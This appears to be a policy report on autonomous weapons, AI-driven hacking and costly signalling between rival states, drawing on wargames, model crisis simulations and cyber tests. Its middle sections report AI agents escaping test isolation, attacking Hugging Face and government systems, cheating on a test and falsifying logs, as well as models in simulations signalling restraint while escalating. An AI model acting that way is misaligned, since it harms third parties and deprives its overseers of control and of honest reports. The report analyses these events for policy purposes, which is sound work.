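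Setting autonomous weapons to hold fire has its own problems. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A drone programmed to shoot at approaching aircraft may not recognise that a pilot is lost, or is dipping his wings to show that he means no harm. A navy that fears losing half its ships to the first salvo will also be unwilling to wait for it. And rivals cannot see the software setting, so a state gains no trust by making its machines hold fire.

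### More weapons per person, fewer lives at stake

As long as every drone needs a pilot, the number of trained pilots limits the number of attacks. Steckler reports that Ukraine deploys about 9,000 drones a day and trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. A new pilot takes about three months to become minimally effective. If one person could launch 50 drones that found their own targets, 100 operators could make 5,000 attacks at once instead of 100.

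More attacks also widen a conflict, because they lead to more mistakes in more places. Suppose one attack in 1,000 hits something it should not, such as a neutral country's ship. A force making 100 attacks a day would make such a mistake about every ten days, while one making 5,000 would make five a day. A pilot's error usually affects one drone, but a flaw in shared software can affect the whole fleet at once, and the victims might think the mistakes were deliberate.

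Autonomous weapons may also make a conflict easier to start. A government that sends drones over a rival's coast instead of pilots does not have to explain deaths to the pilots' families. The rival also finds it easier to shoot, since destroying a drone kills nobody. Each side may therefore take a step that it would have avoided if people had been aboard. But the loss of a drone is also easier to forgive. Unmanned forces make war more likely only if the extra incidents outweigh the milder reactions to each one, and that cannot be determined by calculation.

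*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong et al., 2020) reports on a RAND wargame in which players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asia full of autonomous systems. According to an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the United States and Japan held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences fully automatic, and China only watched. China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port because its AI had recommended it. The American players could not make sense of the blockade, and it failed.

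China next used submarines and drones to try to keep Japanese merchant ships in port, and sank an unmanned cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Nobody had died yet, and the Chinese players may have thought the risk was low. The allies decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China answered with a full missile attack on the allied fleet, which took casualties and withdrew. When the game ended, the Americans were considering an attack on Chinese aircraft carriers.

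The authors concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But the moves also show that each side misjudged what the loss of unmanned craft meant to the other, and that a machine's advice led to a blockade that its target could not interpret. China had given more decisions to machines while keeping people in harm's way, and the allies had done the opposite. The allies' approach was less escalatory, but it let China decide when the conflict would grow. A government that keeps people in the loop may have to accept that disadvantage.

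Players tried to show resolve by changing how autonomous their weapons were, which is the most interesting result for signalling. If switching to automatic can express a readiness to fight, switching back might express restraint, provided the rival notices. However, this was one exploratory game, and other players might have read the same moves differently. The game is evidence that such a chain of events makes sense to the people in it, but it cannot show how likely one is.

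### Language models in simulated crises

In these studies, language models play national leaders rather than steer drones. This matters because armed forces already use such models to advise decision-makers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early experiments. In each run, one model played all eight imaginary countries, which chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and repeated each combination ten times.

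The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and averaged the scores across countries. No model's average fell significantly during the game in any situation. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. All the models built up their armed forces, although the rules rewarded disarmament with greater stability and influence. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7 per cent of its actions, once giving as its reason, "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and Claude 2 and the safety-trained GPT-4 never did.

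These models are now outdated, and their results are a poor guide to how later ones behave. Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results. The large gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that much of the difference came from training. The experiment had no human comparison group, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, according to a summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London.

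Payne's own experiment bears more directly on signals. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models then at the frontier (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally an accident replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

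The models' signals matched their actions about 70 per cent of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 did slightly better, and Gemini managed only 50 per cent. Claude's rate varied with how aggressive its action was. Payne ranked the possible actions on a scale up to 1,000, where 450 was the first use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield and 1,000 was full nuclear war. When Claude acted below 200, its signal matched its action 84 per cent of the time. Between 200 and 500, the two matched only 27 per cent of the time, and Claude acted more aggressively than it had signalled 70 per cent of the time. Above 500, it went beyond its signal 60 per cent of the time. Its rivals had access to this record but did not adapt to it.

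A player's record in small matters was thus a poor guide to its behaviour in large ones. This complicates Jervis's advice to break one big bargain into many small ones, because a player may keep its word when the stakes are low just to build trust it can exploit later.

GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. In games without a deadline, it signalled restraint and then followed through. Its rivals relied on that restraint when they escalated, and they beat it in all four games. When it played a copy of itself in one of these scenarios, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats, although one slowly lost territory. Credible restraint worked against a player that also held back but failed against the others, much as the Stag Hunt predicts.

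GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a fixed last turn, winning six of eight. In one of them it held back for 18 turns, though on the eighteenth it threatened far stronger action than it took. On the next turn it chose a broad nuclear campaign, while Gemini predicted another conventional move. Payne interprets this as GPT-5.2 using its reputation for restraint to launch a surprise attack. In his figures, though, GPT-5.2's signal on that turn exactly matched the action it chose. Gemini had just seen an empty threat and was not ready for a real one. The accident rule then turned the campaign into full nuclear war. Payne's main text also attributes GPT-5.2's only other full nuclear war to the accident rule, though some of his notes describe both wars as choices.

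The ladder also had eight concessions, from a token gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. Rivals de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

Payne says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and his study has no human players to compare them with. He told the models what sort of leaders they were playing and tied the deadlines to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. The turns were not timed, so the games test judgement rather than speed. They still give governments a reason to be cautious about advice from language models, because an assistant that never suggests a concession could escalate a crisis even if a person approves every step.

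### What armed forces were using by 2026

In a joint statement before the Geneva negotiations of November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots said that autonomous weapons were no longer hypothetical. Amnesty's Carolyn Horn said there were growing reports of armed forces testing and deploying them. The statement names no specific weapon or attack, so it does not show how common these weapons are.

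Autonomous weapons appear to have played a limited role so far in the war between Russia and Ukraine, the best-documented case. Each country produces millions of unmanned systems a year, but Steckler finds that the vast majority are far from autonomous and that all still need at least one pilot. Ukrainian companies have added software that recognises targets, steers without satellite navigation and completes the last part of a flight. One company sells a guidance module for $300. Steckler cites an estimate that help with navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Some drones also coordinate in groups, but in January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian drone software company called claims about such groups "overstated".

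Jamming pushes both armies towards autonomy, because a drone that needs no radio link can still operate when radio signals are jammed. But it has also led them to use more and more drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, which defeats jamming and keeps a person in charge of the attack.

Steckler, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts the obstacles to wider use of autonomous systems in the American armed forces into eight groups: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Small drones can't carry much computing power, and the best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but had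 delivered only hundreds by its deadline in August 2025. Most of those were a model that costs about $100,000. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis in Yemen delayed installing an AI update because he was unsure about relying on it in combat.

These constraints make a sudden war between autonomous weapons less likely in the next few years than talk of hyperwar implies, but they don't make the American armed forces restrained. A rival has little reason to read slow purchasing or a battery shortage as a sign of good intentions, since the US government is trying to fix both. In May 2025 the Pentagon also cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 per cent, which removes another obstacle, though Steckler would rather modernise testing than abolish it.

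The obstacles would also be weakest in a major war, when restraint would matter most. Steckler expects a total war with a rival such as China to remove most of them, though not the technical limits or the shortage of factories. War has already reduced one obstacle in Ukraine, where testing and approving an unmanned system took one to two years before the Russian invasion of 2022 and has since taken as little as two weeks.

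## How automated hacking grows in speed and scale

Hacking software avoids most of the obstacles that slow autonomous weapons. It needs no factory or battery, and it runs on the same kind of machine it attacks. In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre predicted that armed forces would adopt AI fastest in hacking, because logistics do not hold it back as they do physical warfare.

Skilled hackers have always been scarce. An intelligence service may need years to train someone to navigate an unfamiliar network, and that person can then work on only a few targets at a time. Once software can do the same job, a government can run a thousand equally skilled copies for the price of the computing.

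Running many copies of the software also makes it easy to attack many targets. Suppose an attempt to break into an average organisation succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A team that tries ten organisations has about a 10 per cent chance of getting into at least one, while software that tries 1,000 will on average get into ten. This helps criminals and spies who don't need a particular target. A government that needs to break into one specific network, such as a rival's air defences, gains less, because repeated attempts on the same network tend to fail for the same reason.

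Automation also shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use. When a software company publishes a repair, or patch, attackers get a hint of where the weakness was. An organisation that installs the patch in three days is safe if attackers need five days to exploit the weakness, but is exposed for almost three days if they need only six hours. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to patch within hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

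Prompt patching does not protect against a "zero-day", a weakness that attackers use before a patch exists. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month a year earlier. That count does not show how many AI helped to find.

### Who gains more from the same tools

Defenders can use the same software to search their own systems for flaws. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks doing this on a test copy of their research platform. AISI reports they found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. NCSC New Zealand suggests that organisations use AI to check their code before putting it into service.

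Defenders see their own code first, and one patch can protect every customer. But an attacker needs only one way in and usually doesn't care what else breaks, while a hospital has to make sure a patch won't stop its equipment from working.

Whether better tools help the defender depends largely on repairs. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses. The defender's software finds 90 per cent of them, and the attacker's software, searching independently, finds 50 per cent. If the defender repairs everything it finds, ten weaknesses remain and the attacker finds five. If better software raises the defender's share to 99 per cent and the attacker's to 90, only one weakness remains and the defender is safer.

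Now suppose the defender repairs only half of the weaknesses it finds. With the older software, it leaves 55 unrepaired, and the attacker finds about 28 of them. With the better software, it leaves about 50, and the attacker finds 45, so the same technical progress has made this defender less safe. Some old systems cannot be patched, and the NCSC wants their owners to replace them or disconnect them from the internet.

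If a company gives defenders a new model first, their head start lasts until attackers get an equally good one. That may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, according to AISI. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, now puts the lag at 4 to 6 months. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) urge the European Union to invest in AI defences and depend less on American models.

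The experts Johnson (2026) interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* think that established security controls can largely manage the threat. If they are right, governments can protect themselves without threatening anyone. In the Stag Hunt, good defences raise S and so lower the trust threshold.

### How fast the skill is growing

To measure progress, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold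 at the faster one.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated that the length of offensive cyber tasks that AI models complete half the time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Because Lyptus used a 50% success rate, its task lengths are not directly comparable with AISI's, but they are growing at a similar pace.

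Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI could not tell how much better, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits the amount of text a model can process in each task, which makes results comparable over time but understates what recent models can do.

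AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on short, expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Short tasks don't show whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in three of ten. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. Both simulated networks were small and undefended, the designers had planted the weaknesses, and the models began with access to the network.

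AISI spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no planted attack route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that price, a thousand GPT-6.2 Astra runs would cost about $168,000.

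These figures come from a network that had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff watching it or responding to attacks. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the computers lacked the latest patches. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error also let both models start further inside the network than the researchers had intended. Haigh warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

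An earlier outside test suggests that models have improved faster at breaking into systems than at avoiding detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* scores the model at 100 per cent for finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but at 52 per cent for evading detection, up from 51. The model also failed against fully hardened targets. AISI nevertheless regards its own results as a minimum, because the Astra models devised and tested new methods in ways AISI had not seen before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

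### A spying campaign with little human labour

Spies were using such software well before these tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out defensive tests.

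Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes of review per four hours of machine work, one person could supervise 24 operations at once.

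People were still in the loop, but they approved attacks based on reports the software had written. Some of these reports listed passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check them. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It could see only how the group used Claude, and it did not explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state.

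A year later, Google's threat researchers described what they called the first fully automated cyberattack. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. A person chose to target French entertainment, media and education websites, but the system developed its attacks and launched them without anyone's approval, according to SlashGear. The researchers found that such tools gain speed but lose stealth, leaving conspicuous traces.

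### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026 AI agents attacked an organisation that no person had chosen as a target. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, on systems it meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the research institute METR found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days.

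The agents were trying to do well in the test, and Fortune (2026) reports that they searched Hugging Face's data for the answers. They also falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to the American broadcaster VOA. An investigator who found those logs could easily have mistaken them for the work of a spy.

OpenAI did not immediately know that its agents were responsible. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). If a military laboratory had run the test and its agents had broken into a foreign ministry, the laboratory's government might have sincerely but wrongly denied involvement. Once the truth came out, the denial would have looked like a lie, and other states would have trusted the government's later assurances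 less.

Agents have reached government systems too. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Other attempts failed, as Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) describes.

Even well-behaved agents will cause incidents if there are enough of them. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of straying into a system it has no permission to enter, the chance that at least one does is about 70 per cent (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). To bring this below 1 per cent, the owner would have to reduce each agent's chance of straying to about one in 120,000.

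In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents exchanged messages and more than half of them took part, so they were not behaving independently. If 1,200 agents behaved identically, a 0.1 per cent chance of straying would produce an incident about once in 1,000 runs, but that incident would involve all 1,200. The average would still be 1.2 strays per run, the same as for independent agents. A government might dismiss a single stray agent as an accident, but it would probably suspect a plan if 1,200 arrived together.

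### Accident, espionage or preparation

Even an intrusion that a government ordered may be defensive. Governments break into foreign networks partly to learn what the other side's hackers are planning and partly to prepare for wartime sabotage. A government that finds an intruder in its power company's computers cannot easily tell which purpose the intruder has, because the same access allows both. If it assumes the worst and breaks into the intruder's networks in return, the other side faces the same problem. Ben Buchanan, an American scholar, calls this the "cybersecurity dilemma" in his 2017 book of that name.

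An intrusion in Canada shows how little a victim may know about an attack. In November 2026, hackers who apparently used AI tools broke into the system the government uses to issue export permits, including permits for nuclear reactors, according to The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). The attacker could have been a foreign intelligence service that wanted to know who buys reactors, a criminal who wanted companies' data to sell, or a hostile government that wanted to be able to disrupt trade. Canada did not name an attacker or say whether information was stolen, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). It also did not link the breach to AI-assisted attacks on the European Commission and on Britain's welfare and pensions department.

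To identify an attacker, investigators look for the tools and habits of known groups, but a clue helps only if some suspects are more likely than others to have left it. The hackers who attacked the European Commission reportedly used ARTEX, an open-source program that carries out attacks largely by itself. Microsoft has found hackers linked to China and to North Korea using the same program, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). Because anyone can obtain ARTEX, finding it on a network does little to identify who put it there. Groups that give the same software the same goal may also leave similar traces.

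The victim has to respond before it knows whether an intrusion is preparation for a real attack. Suppose it would lose 100 by ignoring real preparations and 20 by retaliating against an intrusion that was something else. Retaliating is then the better choice if the chance of a real attack exceeds one in six. Evidence that AI agents often stray by accident could lower a government's estimate below that level. But it would also give every attacker an excuse, and the victim would have little reason to believe a claim of accident unless it could check it.

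The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might not know about an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, and so could not warn its rival.

Automation might ease one part of Buchanan's dilemma. A government confident that it could break into a rival's network within a day of a war starting would have less reason to hide there in peacetime. The rival would then find fewer alarming intrusions, but would also have less warning of an attack. However, AISI's tests come nowhere near justifying that confidence for a defended military network. If automation makes intrusions easier, governments may instead enter more networks and stay in all of them.

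### Will hacking still rarely lead to war?

So far, hacking has seldom provoked military retaliation. Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), attribute this largely to the nature of hacking. Hackers depend on secrecy, which allows a victim to play down an attack or ignore it. It is hard to have an attack ready when a government wants one, and the damage is usually limited. Governments also have a reason to hold back, because an attack may expose the access their spies are using. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces reportedly hacked Iranian systems as a milder response.

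In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described to Americans attacks on the United States that did the same damage by different means. People were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack. Governments do not always share this reluctance. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, although Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire.

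Automation most clearly weakens the argument about timing. If software can find a way into a network in hours, a government no longer has to prepare each attack for months or years. The government also has less reason to protect its existing access, since it can replace any access it loses. Both changes depend on whether software that succeeds in tests also succeeds on networks with people defending them.

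The picture is more mixed for secrecy. Noisy tools and attacks on public services make an intrusion harder to ignore, and the British prime minister spoke publicly about the attack on his pensions department. But a government still needs to know who attacked it before it can retaliate. After its breach, Canada patched systems and contacted the affected users.

The damage in these cases was also temporary. Canada restored its permit system within three days of discovering the breach. The European Commission had restored most of its applications by 19 November, four weeks after detecting the attack. Simultaneous attacks on many organisations could cause longer disruption, because the victims would all need the same few specialists to make repairs. Some damage is permanent even if the computers recover. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave VOA the example of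 an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

The public's milder reaction to hacking may not extend to hacking by machines, since Kreps and Schneider did not ask about software that had chosen its own target. Just Security describes a harsher reaction among experts to errors by AI-directed systems. An accidental attack by an AI agent would be both a hack and such an error, so it is unclear which reaction it would provoke.

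Past restraint in hacking also came partly from the people who chose the targets. An intelligence officer can decide that a hospital or a nuclear command system is too dangerous to hack, but an AI agent pursuing a test score may not make that judgement. A record of carefully chosen operations is therefore a poor guide to the damage stray AI agents will cause.

More intrusions could raise the risk of war even if each one remained unlikely to lead to it. Suppose one serious intrusion in 10,000 provokes military retaliation. With 500 serious intrusions a year, the chance of at least one military response is about 5 per cent. With 50,000, it is more than 99 per cent. The rate of retaliation may well fall as governments get used to intrusions, or because most of the additional ones are minor, but it would have to fall a hundredfold to keep the yearly risk at about 5 per cent.

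Governments still have time to investigate a cyberattack before they retaliate. An investigation takes days or weeks, during which a government can question its rival and repair its systems. It would lose that time if it let its software strike back automatically, as in the exchange between the two drone fleets. It might also strike the wrong country, because software can respond long before anyone has worked out where the attack came from.

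## What makes a signal of peaceful intent believable

If a government questions its rival about an intrusion, the rival will probably say it meant no harm. The rival gives up nothing by saying this, and an expansionist rival has its own reason to say it, because a government that trusts it arms more slowly and is easier to exploit.

To learn anything from a signal, the government has to judge how likely each kind of state would be to send it. Signals separate when only one kind of state sends them and pool when both kinds do. Many fall somewhere in between. Suppose that of 100 possible rivals, 50 are security seekers and 50 are expansionists. All the security seekers and a share m of the expansionists would promise in public to keep an officer in charge of every strike. The promise then comes from 50 security seekers and 50m expansionists, so the chance that a rival making it is a security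 seeker is

50/(50 + 50m) = 1/(1 + m).

If every expansionist makes the promise, m is 1 and the government's trust stays at one half. If none does, m is 0 and trust rises to 1. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the trust threshold was two thirds. If security seekers keep the promise and expansionists break it, trust reaches that threshold only when m is at most one half, so the signal can be useful even if as many as half of expansionists send it.

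A more suspicious government needs a better signal. If it initially puts the chance that its rival is a security seeker at only one in four, the promise raises that estimate to two in three only if no more than one in six expansionists would make it.

Some security seekers may also stay silent because they find the signal too risky. If 60 per cent of them send it and 30 per cent of expansionists do, trust still rises from one half to two thirds, because security seekers are still twice as likely to send it. Silence then lowers trust only to about 36 per cent. It would prove a rival's hostility only if every security seeker sent the signal.

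### A price that expansionists won't pay

If sending the signal requires the same sacrifice from both kinds of state, increasing that sacrifice will not deter expansionists while leaving security seekers willing to send it. Suppose being trusted is worth 2 to a security seeker and 3 to an expansionist, which can benefit from its rival's restraint and then exploit it. If the signal requires a sacrifice of 1, both send it. If it requires 2.5, only the expansionist does, so the signal is evidence of bad intentions. Above 3, neither sends it.

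Now suppose the state can show its intentions by giving up a first-strike capability, such as a drone force built to destroy the rival's airfields in the first hour of a war. A security seeker loses 1 by doing so, because it never meant to strike first but gives up some insurance. An expansionist loses 4, because its plans depended on that force. Since being believed is worth 2 to the security seeker and 3 to the expansionist, disarming leaves the security seeker better off by 1 and the expansionist worse off by 1. Only the security seeker disarms, so its rival can believe it. Any other act would be equally believable if the security seeker lost less than 2 by it and the expansionist lost more than 3.

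Threats are easier to make believable than reassurances in one respect. A state that is ready to fight for an island usually values it more than a bluffer does, so it will pay a fee that the bluffer won't. With reassurance, the fee is meant to screen out aggressive states that pretend to be peaceful, but those states have the most to gain by paying it.

The losses of 1 and 4 depend on the technology. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, make it cheaper to turn civilian AI to military use and so make a state's intentions harder to read. An expansionist state that could rebuild its drone software from a civilian model within weeks might lose only 2 by giving that software up. In that case, it would disarm, gain 3 from being trusted, and rearm.

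The security seeker's costs can rise too. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European policy institute cep, argues that without verifiable international commitments, unilateral ethical limits on Western military AI would put the West at a disadvantage and not bring the benefits that might justify them. In the example, a limit that the rival can't see costs the security seeker 1 and earns it nothing. The objection is much weaker for limits that a state would want anyway, such as tests that stop its drones from hitting its own troops.

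### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 James Fearon described two ways to make a signal costly, which he called tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added installment costs and reducible costs by separating whether the state incurs a cost now or later from whether the amount depends on the state keeping its word. In a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI.

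A state ties its hands when it accepts a penalty that applies only if it later breaks its word. One of CSET's examples is a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. A defence ministry might announce that no autonomous weapon will enter service without certain tests. If it then skips the tests, voters, allies or rivals may punish it. Tying hands suits reassurance well because a state that keeps its word faces no penalty.

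The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint deters a state only if the breach is likely enough to be exposed. Suppose an expansionist state gains 3 units from being trusted and loses 6 if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, its expected loss is only 1.2, far less than its gain. The chance would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter it. Whoever learns of the breach must also want to punish it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would turn on their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States.

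A sunk cost is one that a state pays up front and cannot recover, whatever it does later. CSET gives the example of large investments in AI testing facilities. Spending alone does not distinguish peaceful states from expansionist ones because, like the equal fee in the earlier example, it costs both the same. Expansionist states also want weapons that work, so they too have reason to invest in testing. Facilities like those Scharre proposed might still reassure a rival that fears accidents more than aggression.

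A state pays an installment cost over time, for instance by keeping up verification of its AI systems or accounting for the use of AI chips in its data centres. Quek points out that the state may be able to stop paying. Suppose inspections cost 0.1 a year. A security seeker that intends to accept them for ten years expects to pay 1, while an expansionist that plans to expel the inspectors after two years expects to pay 0.2. Because the expansionist can make the same promise at a lower expected cost, the reassurance comes after the announcement, as each further year of inspections rules out the expansionists that would have stopped by then.

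A reducible cost is one that a state pays upfront and partly recovers if it keeps its word. CSET suggests investing in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can examine. Suppose this costs 4, and a state that keeps officers in charge of strikes recovers 3 because the officers make better decisions. If a state that removes the officers recovers nothing, the net costs are 1 and 4, the same as for the first-strike force. But an expansionist may also find interpretable models useful. If it recovered 2, its net cost would be only 2, and it would send the signal too.

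Quek's cases of reducible costs mostly concern threats. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. The preparations would have reduced the harm of a war to the United States, and so made its threat to fight more believable. A state can make a promise of restraint more believable in the same way, by preparing to keep it. If it trains enough officers to approve every strike, it can more easily keep a promise that they will do so.

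Most signals belong to more than one of the four kinds. When a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. A state that invites inspectors to its drone bases takes on an installment cost by paying for the visits over time, and it also ties its hands because the inspectors make a breach more likely to be discovered.

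### How large the first step should be

A government that thinks its rival is probably expansionist may not dare to give up its whole drone force. It could start with a smaller concession, but an expansionist state might make the same concession to gain more later. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, conclude that signals of restraint will nearly always be either too dangerous for a peaceful state to send or too small to prove anything.

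Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, reached the more hopeful result that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of his model. Each state chooses whether to hold back or race, sees what the other did, and then chooses again. The second round is the main contest, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by a number that represents how much is at stake.

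In the second round, mutual restraint is worth 2 to a security seeker, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 1. For an expansionist, these two values are reversed. Both types get 0 from mutual racing and −1 if they hold back while their rival races.

Suppose each state thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is a security seeker, which is below this game's trust threshold of one half. Suppose also that both rounds matter equally, and that a state holds back in the second round only if both held back in the first. A security seeker that holds back in the first round breaks even on average in that round. It then has a one in three chance of getting 2 in the second, so its average total is about 0.67. The security seeker therefore holds back, because racing first would get it only about 0.33 on average and then nothing in the second round, when its rival would take it for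 an expansionist.

The expansionist gets a payoff of about 0.67 by racing at once. If it pretends to be peaceful, it loses about 0.33 in the first round and gains about 0.67 in the second by exploiting a trusting rival, for a total of 0.33. It therefore races at once, which reveals that it is expansionist. Two security seekers hold back, recognise each other, and cooperate in the main contest even though they began with little trust.

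The signal separates the two kinds of state only if the first round's stakes are neither too small nor too large relative to the second's. If they are 0.4 times the second round's, the expansionist gets about 0.27 by racing at once and 0.53 by pretending to be peaceful, so it pretends. If they are three times as large, the security seeker gets 1 by racing and 0.67 by holding back, so it races. When trust starts at one third, the first round's stakes must be between two thirds and twice those of the second for the signal to work.

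In later work, Kydd stressed that some suitable range of stakes exists however little the two states trust each other, which counters the claim that such signals are impossible. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. With these payoffs, and with trust t below one half, the first round's stakes must lie between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t). That range is 0.5 to 1 when trust is 25 per cent, but only 0.20 to 0.25 when it is 10 per cent. No government can measure the stakes of a drone agreement that precisely, so two very distrustful security seekers could easily choose a step that is too small or too large.

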